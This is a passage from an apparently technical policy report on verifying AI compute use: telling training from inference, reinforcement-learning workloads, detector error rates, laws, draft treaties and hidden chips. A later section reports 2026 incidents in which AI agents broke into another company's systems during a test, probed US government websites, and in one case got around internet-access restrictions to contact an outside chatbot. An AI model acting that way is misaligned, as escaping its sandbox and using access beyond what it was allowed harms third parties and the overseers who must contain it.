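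Cryptographic proofs have a similar limit. They let a provider show that it followed a certain calculation without revealing the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its proofs concern a simplified reference version of the model, and the paper warns that they aren't evidence that the original service ran earlier. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to cover the calculation that a commercial service performs, but its proof shows only that the provider has a valid record of the work, not which GPU did it. The paper adds that producing such a record afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest inference. This helps a customer, because cheating would save the provider no computation, but it is less useful to a treaty inspector, because a government might do the declared inference on chips the inspector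 doesn't know about while the declared chips trained a model. Kimpson and colleagues also cite an attack in which a model that requires almost no computation passes some proofs of this kind.

Taps on every cable would close part of this gap. An answer from elsewhere would have to enter the site through a monitored link, and the verifier would have a hash of it. Proofs and taps therefore complement each other, although nobody has tested them together.

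### Adding up the chip time

Once a verifier has confirmed the declared work, the last step is to check whether that work accounts for everything the chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this "compute accounting", using the term more strictly than in customer billing. The operator proves what each workload was and shows that together the workloads add up to the data center's full capacity.

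The computation an operator declares rarely matches exactly what its chips performed. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. An operator could falsely claim to have done this and use the extra computation for something else.

The gap between declared computation and capacity is larger for inference. DeepSeek's service needed about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP per day on an average of 1,814 GPUs. At the H100's top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, that many GPUs could perform 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP per day, so an honest declaration would account for only 20 percent of the site's capacity. Much of the rest is probably time the processors spend waiting for memory during decode, but this calculation can't confirm that.

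A verifier could instead count hours, by re-running a sample of the declared work on the same type of chip and timing it. If the declared work needs 95 percent of the hours in the log, much less remains unexplained. But a chip that is waiting for memory still has spare arithmetic capacity, so counting hours can't fully rule out undeclared work. A signature check would help even when the serving is genuine, because it compares the chip's current with that of ordinary serving.

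The verifier also has to know that no workload is missing from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests building the declaration into the software that starts each job. The operator would label every workload as training or inference and state where the model and data are in memory. The system would then issue a signed certificate, which the verifier could test later in a trusted cluster. To prevent an operator from deleting certificates or running some chips outside the system, each chip would check that the others in its cluster were following the same procedure. The scheme depends on chips and processors that can show whether anyone has tampered with their startup software.

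## Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other mixed work

If operators have to label every workload as training or inference, some of their most important work won't fit either label. Reinforcement learning alternates between the two, and developers also run a lot of inference solely to produce training data.

### How reinforcement learning uses the machines

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of from existing text. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, divide each step of a run into three stages:

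- **Rollout.** GPUs run the current model on a batch of prompts and generate several attempts at each one, usually 16 in the researchers' own production system. This is ordinary inference, mostly decode.
- **Reward.** A grader scores each attempt. For code, it can simply run tests. For other tasks, a second model may do the scoring, which takes one forward pass. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes the time this takes as negligible.
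- **Training.** GPUs run the attempts through the model again, forward and backward, and update the parameters.

One common method compares each attempt with the others at the same prompt. If 4 of 16 attempts pass the tests and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts then count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25, and the update makes the model more likely to produce text like the successes. The next step needs new attempts because the model has changed. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that pre-training doesn't have to generate new text at each step, since its text stays the same throughout.

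### How much of a run is inference

He et al. measured runs with 32-billion-parameter models and a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. Generation took 91 percent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 percent for a coding model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95 percent.

Suppose the mathematics run uses 64 GPUs, or 1,536 GPU-hours a day, and all of them switch together between generating and updating. A perfect training detector that judged each GPU from moment to moment would label about 1,398 of those hours as inference or idle time. It would label at most 138 as training, because that figure also includes the scoring and, in some runs, a forward pass through a reference copy of the model.

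Other measurements are lower. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70 percent at the same 16,000-token limit, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives at least 50 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four GPUs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, says that the update takes about as long as the generation. The higher figures come from researchers proposing ways to speed up generation, who had a reason to study runs in which it was slow. Answer length also matters a lot. In one run that He and colleagues describe, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps.

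Counting operations instead of hours nearly reverses the result. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so if the developer trains once on every token, generation accounts for

2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25 percent

of the computation. A reference model of the same size would raise the inference share to 40 percent, and discarding some of the attempts would raise it further. Generation takes so much more of the time because decode waits on memory and because GPUs wait for one another. The first GPU to finish its answers in one step sat idle for about 76 percent of the generation stage. A rule that counts GPU-hours could therefore call a run mostly inference when a rule that counts FLOP would call it mostly training.

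The label also depends on the length of the observation window. According to *SortedRL*, generating one batch typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. If generation takes up 91 percent of a step, the update takes at most two minutes. A classifier that judged 30-second windows would correctly label 30 to 40 windows in a row as inference, then three or four as training. A verifier who asked whether each GPU had done any training in the past hour would label the whole run as training.

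The detection rates that Kimpson and colleagues found for the power tracker they tested don't apply to a run like this, because their simulated training run kept up its rhythm for the full five minutes of each recording. A two-minute update would fill less than half of a recording, and most recordings would contain no update at all. A slower pattern may be detectable instead. Power should fall as GPUs finish their answers and jump when the update starts, about every 20 minutes.

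### When generation and updates happen in different places

Many newer systems run weight updates and generation on different GPUs. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes an experiment with 32 GPUs for updates and 40 for generation. A perfect detector would label those 40, or 56 percent of the total, as inference, however long it monitored them. *RollArt* (2025) describes systems that also use different chips for each task, with Nvidia's H800 for updates because of its computing power and the H20 for generation because of its memory bandwidth. An order for chips suited to generation could therefore be part of a training project.

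The two groups of GPUs don't have to share a building either. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by running updates on central machines while contributors' computers around the world generated the attempts. The contributors supplied most of the computing power, and consumer GPUs were sufficient for their work. *AuroraRL* (2026) presents a system with one central training cluster and generation spread over several cloud providers or regions. An inspector at one of the generating sites would correctly find only inference, even though its output is used for training elsewhere.

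One unusual sign of a site that generates outputs for reinforcement learning is that it keeps receiving new parameters. Every group of generating machines needs the new version after each update, whereas a site that only serves users can keep the same model for weeks. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so one update every 20 minutes means about 53 MB per second, over 400 times the 1 Mb/s cap that Scher and Thiergart used as an illustration.

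Developers can shrink this traffic by sending only the changes, because many of the stored numbers stay the same from one update to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports reductions of up to about 100-fold with no loss of accuracy, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a live test of a similar method over the public internet. After a 100-fold reduction, the run in the example needs about four times the bandwidth the cap allows. If the generating machines waited for each version, the cap would slow the run about fourfold, far less than the hundredfold slowdown it was meant to impose on ordinary training. The cap would still be a serious obstacle for larger models, since a compressed update to Llama 3.1 405B would take 18 hours to arrive.

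Some developers also run this generation stage on the same system as customers' requests. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two language models, describes a single inference system that handles customer traffic, evaluations and the generation stage of reinforcement learning. A verifier who re-ran a sample of the system's answers could confirm which model produced them, but not what the developer did with them afterwards. The verifier would learn more from the number of model versions. Repeating an answer requires the exact parameters that produced it, and a reinforcement learning run of 320 steps goes through about 320 sets of parameters. An operator that had declared one fixed model could not account for the additional sets.

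### Fine-tuning as a policy problem

Fine-tuning raises the opposite difficulty. The GPUs run the same cycle as in pre-training, so a detector that labels the job as training is right, but the rule may not be concerned with a job of that size. Suppose a company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own documents. This takes

6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

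or a little over four hours on eight H100s at 34 percent of their top speed. It would take about 2.4 million such jobs to reach the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. A rule aimed at frontier training would want to let this job through, and for that the verifier needs to know its size as well as its type.

LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added parameters. The GPU can skip most of the calculation of parameter changes, which is normally half of the backward pass, so the total falls from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 4. The optimizer update shrinks much more. If the added parameters amount to 1 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model, the update takes about a third of a millisecond instead of about 33 milliseconds. Gargiulo and Kulp note that this shorter update makes LoRA harder to detect.

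A threshold on size has a problem that better sensors wouldn't solve, which is deciding what training to count. A small amount of further training can build on a very large amount of earlier training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such case. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, started from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters that another company had developed. It trained the model further on code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, and it describes the result as a frontier-level coding model. If a rule counts only Cursor's own computation, it leaves out the pre-training that the result depends on. If it counts the pre-training too, then anyone who spends four hours adapting a frontier model has exceeded the threshold.

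### Inference that serves development

Developers also use models to write training text for other models. This work should be labeled inference, because the hardware runs batch inference and no parameters change. Regulators trying to slow AI development might still want to count it, especially if generating data becomes most of the cost of training, as Scher and Thiergart think it could. Proving that the work contributes to training would be harder than in reinforcement learning, because the generating machines don't need new parameters and the developer can store the text for months before training on it somewhere else.

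Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, can involve even more inference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a student model generates text, a teacher model processes that text, and training machines update the student to match the teacher's predictions. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, each token takes 2 FLOP per student parameter for generation, 20 for the teacher's forward pass and 6 for training, so training is 21 percent of the total. The network traffic may be more distinctive, because the teacher's servers in Beam's system send back internal results instead of text. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, these results would take up about 32 KB per token, compared with about two bytes for the token itself.

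An evaluation has a model attempt a set of tasks and scores the results, like a step of reinforcement learning without the update. Regulators would usually want to allow evaluations, since they and developers use them to find out what a model can do. But Kimpson and colleagues warn that some kinds of batch inference, including bulk evaluation, may look like training in power measurements. An honest operator could therefore set off an alarm by testing its models thoroughly.

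AI agents that do research write code, run commands and read the results. On the GPU, this is decode with repeated bursts of prefill as new results come in. The agent's own work is inference, while any training job it starts on other GPUs needs a separate label. A rule against automated AI research would have to cover the agent itself. Power or traffic readings would be of little help in enforcing it, because an agent that repairs a shop's website uses the hardware in much the same way as one that designs a new training method.

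Some systems could also learn from their users while serving them. This is training because it changes the model's parameters, even if the updates are a tiny part of the system's computation. If DeepSeek had trained on 1 percent of the 434 billion tokens that its models computed in a day, it would have used about 10^21 FLOP, or 3 percent of the computation it used for serving. Over a year, these updates would have added up to about a tenth of the computation in V3's original training run. No single update would come near a compute threshold, so a rule that uses one would have to count the updates together.

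### What the detection experiments covered

The main detection studies covered little of this mixed work:

| Workload | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Kimpson and colleagues (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small background jobs |
| LoRA | 42 undisguised runs | 170 undisguised traces | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | No | No | No | No |
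| Synthetic data or distillation | No | No | No | No |
| Evaluation | No | No | Only during fine-tuning | Discussed, not tested |
| Research agents | No | No | No | No |
| Models that learn while in use | Only in disguised runs | No | No | No |

Reinforcement learning is the most important gap in the evidence. Rahman and Tajdari report high accuracy on supervised training, fine-tuning and disguised versions of them. Their classifier would probably recognize the update stage of reinforcement learning too, because the GPUs run the same forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update as in fine-tuning. Its label for the generation stage is harder to predict, because that stage resembles busy, many-user serving, which they didn't test.

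In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, small fine-tuning jobs ran in both the permitted and the prohibited version of the data center, so the alarm threshold already allowed for them. This is somewhat encouraging, but a site permitted to run larger fine-tuning jobs would need a new threshold.

### Where companies drew the line in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide which activities to stop after their models broke into other organizations' systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. A training detector would have labeled that test as inference.

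OpenAI's first response concerned training. Axios reported on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that its largest planned frontier run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company both halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

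In September, OpenAI announced a second, much broader pause, saying it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that this followed a September 20 incident in which an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI defined the pause by how capable the models were and whether they could use tools, though much of the press called it a training pause.

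A verifier with a good training detector could have helped check the August pause by confirming that the updates had stopped. The detector would have been much less useful in September, because a GPU does the same work when it generates text for an agent with internet access as when it answers a question about cooking. The verifier would have needed to know which model was running and what it could access.

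These pauses are good evidence that engineers dealing with a misbehaving agent don't consider inference safe. They are weaker evidence about treaties, because the companies were trying to contain systems they already had, whereas a treaty on training is meant to prevent more capable ones from being built.

### Whether the distinction still matters

The case against relying on the distinction between training and inference has grown stronger since regulators first wrote thresholds for training compute. Computation at inference can now make models more capable. Reinforcement learning adds a practical problem, because most of the GPU time in a training project may be spent on inference, at sites that never update a parameter. A verifier who estimated the size of the 64-GPU mathematics run only from the time spent on updates would underestimate it by a factor of at least 11.

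The main counterargument is Rahman and Tajdari's physical one, that a developer can't eliminate the update and still have a model that learns. The systems papers INTELLECT-2 and AuroraRL support them in one respect, because both keep the updates on central machines however widely developers distribute the generation. Those machines need memory for gradients and optimizer state, and they may have to exchange a lot of data, since the gradients of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 128 GB at 32 bits each.

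Updates also still use enough GPUs for random checks to find them. If a developer split 100,000 GPUs in the same 91-to-9 ratio, 9,000 would do the updates, and 60 randomly placed probes would have a better than 99 percent chance of at least one being on those 9,000.

The argument for detecting updates is therefore convincing for a rule about whether anyone is training a model at a monitored site, but much less so for a rule meant to limit how fast AI improves or what agents are allowed to do. The argument also depends on the verifier knowing where all the large clusters are. If the 9,000 GPUs were in an undeclared building, no test would detect training on the other 91,000, and the best remaining clue would be the new parameters that arrived every 20 minutes.

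## What regulators can require and how they could combine the evidence

Every method described so far depends on someone having the right to use it. As of early December 2026, the main US and European laws let officials learn how much compute a developer says it used to train a model, but they don't provide for measuring what a data center's chips are doing.

### The executive order's two thresholds

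The former US executive order on AI, Executive Order 14110, came closest to covering both the work and the hardware. It required two kinds of report:

- Developers had to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.
- Owners had to report the location and total computing power of any large cluster. This meant machines in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

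At 10^15 operations per second per chip, the cluster threshold corresponds to 100,000 H100s. Running at 34 percent of their top speed, they would finish a 10^26 training run in about 34 days. The cluster reports would have given the government a list of sites able to do a reportable run in about a month. But Colossus 1's entry would have been the same when it trained models and after it switched to serving them. The reports on training runs would have shown the difference only if developers were honest. A developer that called its training run inference would have filed nothing, and officials had no measurements to check its claim.

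The networking condition left another gap. Ten sites with 20,000 H100s each would all have been below the cluster threshold, even if a developer used a low-communication method to train one model across them.

While the order was in force, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggested adding usage reports and audits. One option was to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. Like the timed tests that Monfared and colleagues later proposed, these challenges could expose training on chips that are supposed to be idle, but not on chips whose owner says they are serving users.

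### Laws on developers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. By the estimate used earlier, DeepSeek V3 used about a third of that threshold. According to the Act's explanatory text, the total includes compute for everything done to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Some batch inference therefore counts toward the training total, even though a sensor on the GPU would correctly label it inference.

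Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, including figures for the compute, time and energy that training took. It can also evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could compare the energy figure with electricity bills. But the provisions on general-purpose models don't give it any right to install meters or sensors in a data center.

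California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a frontier-developer law. These laws regulate developers rather than data centers, so state officials would normally learn about a training run from the company that ran it.

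California's protection for whistleblowers may be more useful to a verifier than the reports, because an engineer can know that a "serving" cluster is training a model without using a classifier. But it mainly covers employees whose job is to manage safety risks.

### Rules on cloud customers and chips

Cloud rules apply to the companies that run the hardware. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have made the provider, rather than the developer, responsible for noticing a training run.

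More recent measures focus on keeping advanced chips from China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16 to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Members of Congress were also trying to add chip provisions to the annual defense bill. One would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to track where exported chips are.

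These measures concern who uses a chip and where it is, so a ban on remote access would apply both to a Chinese company that wanted to serve a chatbot and to one that wanted to train a model. The measures may still lead to better records. A 2026 legal advisory on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, warns data center operators that they can be liable for restricted chips their tenants bring in. It advises them to know who owns the GPUs, who has access to them and what they are used for. An operator that followed this advice would have something close to a declaration from each tenant, but no way to check it.

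### Disclosure bills

Several bills in Congress would make data centers report on themselves. The descriptions below come from King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) and Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026).

| Bill | Sites covered | What operators would report | Progress |
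|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | 25 MW or more | Electricity, water, backup power | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act | Above 50 MW | Environmental impacts | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Sites mainly used for computing | Electricity load | Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance it |

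None of these bills separates training from inference. The environmental bill covers sites that house either, and the jobs bill lists "AI training or inference" as a single use. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects more data center bills from the Democratic majorities that take over in January, but considers the bills' scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

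Regulators could still use yearly electricity figures to put an upper limit on how much computation a site had done, but the figures would not cover smaller sites. At the 1.4 kW per GPU estimated for Colossus, 25 MW is enough for about 18,000 GPUs, while the 2,048 that trained DeepSeek V3 would need only about 3 MW. An annual total also doesn't show how the load rises and falls over time.

Ohio congressman Greg Landsman plans a larger bill for the new Congress that would prohibit secrecy agreements between developers and public officials (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). The ban might help outside analysts more than a formal reporting duty would, because they rely on permits and utility figures to interpret satellite images.

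A companion to the 25 MW bill would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before developers put them on the market. The agency would receive each model's parameters and the software needed to run it. King & Spalding notes that the companion bill defines frontier models by what they can do, not by training compute. Regulators would therefore not have to measure training, but a developer that used a model only internally might never have to give the agency access.

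### The accord's auditors

Private auditors may soon have the best view inside US data centers. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on controls for frontier models. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA (2026), a Singaporean broadcaster.

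According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the auditors will assess whether a company's controls work in both training and deployment. To do that well, an auditor would probably want to know which models are running on which machines, and could ask for the job records. But Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord isn't legally binding, sets no technical standard for the audits and names no agency to supervise them. If a company refused to hand over its job records, the auditor could resign or complain to the board, but nobody would have to tell a regulator.

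### From a flag to a finding

Suppose a regulator did obtain readings from every GPU. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier wrongly flags 3.06 percent of 30-second windows in which a GPU isn't training. At a site with 10,000 GPUs that only serve users, that means

10,000 × 0.0306 = 306

false flags in each window, or about 880,000 a day. The rate for inference alone could be higher or lower.

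One remedy is a persistence rule, under which the regulator ignores a GPU until the classifier has flagged it several times in a row. If each error were independent of the last, each extra window required would multiply false alarms by 0.0306. Requiring two flags in a row would leave about 27,000 false alarms a day, four would leave 25, and six would leave about one every six weeks. Six windows take three minutes, a trivial delay in catching a run that lasts for months.

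Errors probably aren't independent, though, because a classifier tends to mislabel the same programs repeatedly. In the extreme case, the same 306 GPUs run a prefill program that always looks like training, and the regulator gets 306 alarms no matter how many windows the rule requires.

A long persistence rule would also miss reinforcement learning. In the mathematics run described earlier, each update takes at most two minutes, or four windows, so a rule that required six flagged windows in a row would never raise an alarm. Counting flags over a whole day would work better. A GPU that only served users would get about 88 flags in 2,880 windows, and if errors were independent, that count would typically vary by about 9. A GPU that spent 9 percent of its time on updates would get around 340. The estimate of 340 assumes that the classifier treats the generation stage like other inference, which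 nobody has tested.

The regulator could also add up the flags for the whole site. The usual variation in the total is

standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

where N is the number of GPUs, p is the false-alarm rate, and ρ is the correlation between errors on any two GPUs. With 10,000 GPUs and no correlation, the total would typically vary by about 17 around its average of 306. A hidden run on 100 of the GPUs would add about 96 flags, which would be obvious within a single window.

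If ρ is only 0.01, the typical variation rises to about 170, and 96 extra flags no longer stand out. A run would need roughly 1,000 GPUs to stand out as clearly as before. A correlation that small could easily arise when many users submit long documents at the same time of day, or when the operator updates its serving software. Monitoring more GPUs hardly helps, because the correlated part of the variation grows in proportion to the number of GPUs.

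Regulators would learn more by checking whether the flagged GPUs start and stop together, as they would in a training run, or are scattered among different services. A site-wide power meter tests this directly. The day-long version of the power tracker has a false-alarm limit of 0.1 percent per run, so if regulators used it at 100 sites and restarted it every week, they should expect at most about five false alarms a year. That would be manageable, if the simulated results hold at real data centers.

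Combining two kinds of evidence helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of two tests catches 90 percent of hidden runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest sites in a year. If their errors are independent, both tests will flag 81 percent of hidden runs and one honest site in 10,000, and at least one test will flag 99 percent of hidden runs. If half of each test's false alarms come from the same type of batch inference, both tests will flag about one honest site in 200. A regulator could reasonably question the operator after either alarm, and send inspectors only if both tests raise alarms or the operator's explanation is inadequate.

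### What inspectors would look for

An inspector who arrives with a list of flagged GPUs and times has a much easier job than one who has to search a whole site. The inspector can start by comparing the job log for those machines with the power and network records for the same hours. If the log shows a document-processing service, there should be documents going in and text coming out.

Inspectors could then look in memory for gradients and optimizer state. These disappear when a job ends, so inspectors would have to arrive with little notice. Stored files last longer, so inspectors could also check storage for dozens of slightly different versions of the same model, which a site that only serves one fixed model has no obvious reason to keep. They could also re-run part of the declared work and question engineers separately. Belfield also proposes that they check the chips for tampering and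 compare their findings with earlier usage reports.

An operator might refuse to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests that a verifier could then presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Some inspections will be inconclusive. For those cases, Koopmanschap and Barten propose, as a fallback, switching the hardware off and checking that it stays off. This doesn't require telling training from inference, but it would be a harsh response to a false alarm at a site with millions of users.

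### A treaty that limits training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft agreement of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress toward AI much more capable than people, while existing models stayed in use. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could continue to use R1 itself.

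Monitoring would begin by determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features in the chips will eventually reveal this. Until then, inspectors would have continuous physical access. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s running at 34 percent of their top speed would need about three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost six years to reach 10^24. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, in two years the same 16 chips could match a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP in about eight months. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, and governments would rely on interviews,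 whistleblowers and intelligence to find forbidden research.

The plan depends on existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well, with more invasive monitoring. The companies' decisions in 2026 to halt some inference with tools suggest that the safety of running existing models is already in doubt.

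Two other draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would also ban processing speeds above 10^19 or 10^20 operations per second. A speed limit is easier to check because an inspector can count chips without examining what they run. But if it applied to a whole site, the higher limit would ban sites with more than about 100,000 H100s, including those that only serve users.

### Six layers of evidence

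Baker and colleagues set out three things a verifier would have to establish under almost any rule on large-scale AI, without proposing a particular treaty: that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centers aren't doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center. They describe six sources of evidence, or layers, and argue that a full version of any one of them could establish all three. The comparison below adds the treaty draft's resident inspectors and a rough judgment of what each source could expose.

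| Source of evidence | Access needed | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records made inside the chip | Some features are common, but less secure chips may need replacing | Potentially everything the chip runs |
| Network taps | Devices on links between chips | Possible to add to existing sites; the strongest versions need new hardware | Parameters, data and code in transit |
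| Power meters and similar sensors | Devices outside the chips, plus a trusted site for re-running work | Unsolved technical problems | Timing and size of jobs; models and data during re-runs |
| Whistleblowers | Employees willing to report | Ready soonest | Whatever the employee knows |
| Interviews | Employees whom inspectors choose | Has precedents | Whatever questions draw out |
| National intelligence | No cooperation needed | Already in use | No agreed limit |
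| Resident inspectors | Continuous access to the chips | Possible once governments agree | Layout, scale and working practices |

The three technical layers could provide the most precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers solve many of the remaining problems. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large training run disguised as a serving business would probably need a lot of people to keep quiet.

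Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for unfinished technology. An inspector who can walk through the building and read the code doesn't need a perfect power classifier. This is a good reason not to wait for the technical layers, but it also means an agreement made soon would expose more secrets than one made later.

Regulators should judge a combination of layers by its weakest point, because an operator who wants to cheat will choose that point. If a verifier would catch 99 percent of hidden runs at known sites but only 20 percent at secret ones, a government with a secret site faces a 20 percent risk of being caught, and better sensors at known sites don't change that. Baker and colleagues also warn that small violations of several kinds, each too small to distinguish from measurement error, could add up to a large one.

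### Sites that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem similarly. A verifier has to stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find chips that are already elsewhere. They conclude that existing proposals focus on monitored sites, but that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail as the amount of compute that matters shrinks.

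Their estimates of what outsiders can see are worrying given the treaty draft's limit. The last column below assumes that the chips run at 34 percent of their top speed.

| Hidden H100s | What outsiders could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant on a small building, drawing about 10 MW | 3.4 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 34 days |
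| 100 | A 12-meter container | 340 days |

Satellites can usually find the first of these if nobody has tried to conceal it. In one test, an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could stay hidden if deliberately concealed. A site at the edge of what satellites can detect could exceed the draft's limit in less than a week, and a container could do it within a year.

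Satellites therefore can't enforce a 10^24 limit, and the agreement would depend mainly on tracking chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as it took to train GPT-6 Astra. These untraced chips look like a bigger problem than telling training from inference at declared sites, at least when an agreement starts.

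### Whether better detection exposes too much

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the history of the nuclear test ban to argue that better monitoring may not make an AI agreement easier to reach. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year on its territory to verify a ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

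Inspections can expose secrets when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. A missile silo has one purpose, and inspectors can count silos by satellite without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to enter the plant, where there may be valuable trade secrets. AI data centers are somewhere in between, because they are large and visible, but the same chips may serve customers, analyze intelligence and train models. A monitor trying to distinguish training from the other work may also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

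Daley thinks these concerns feed one another. A government that fears spying restricts the data it shares. The other side is then less certain that the first government is complying, and its politicians demand more access, which worries the first government more. AI can speed this up, because a rival can use better analysis to extract more secrets from the same readings, as well as more evidence of cheating. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data using the systems available in ten years.

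Letting only conclusions leave the site, and as few as possible, would partly address this problem. Labeling every 30-second window on 100,000 GPUs would produce 288 million labels a day, enough to reconstruct much of a developer's schedule. One conclusion per site per day would reveal far less, though it could still show when a laboratory starts and stops its experiments. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but not in a full monitoring system facing a hostile state.

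How much secrecy is at stake also depends on how much an agreement covers. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, which would exclude most companies and universities. The treaty draft covers clusters of more than 16 H100s, so it would affect far more of them. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information but accept that risk because they consider uncontrolled AI development much more dangerous. A government that doesn't share their view of the danger has little reason to accept the same risk.

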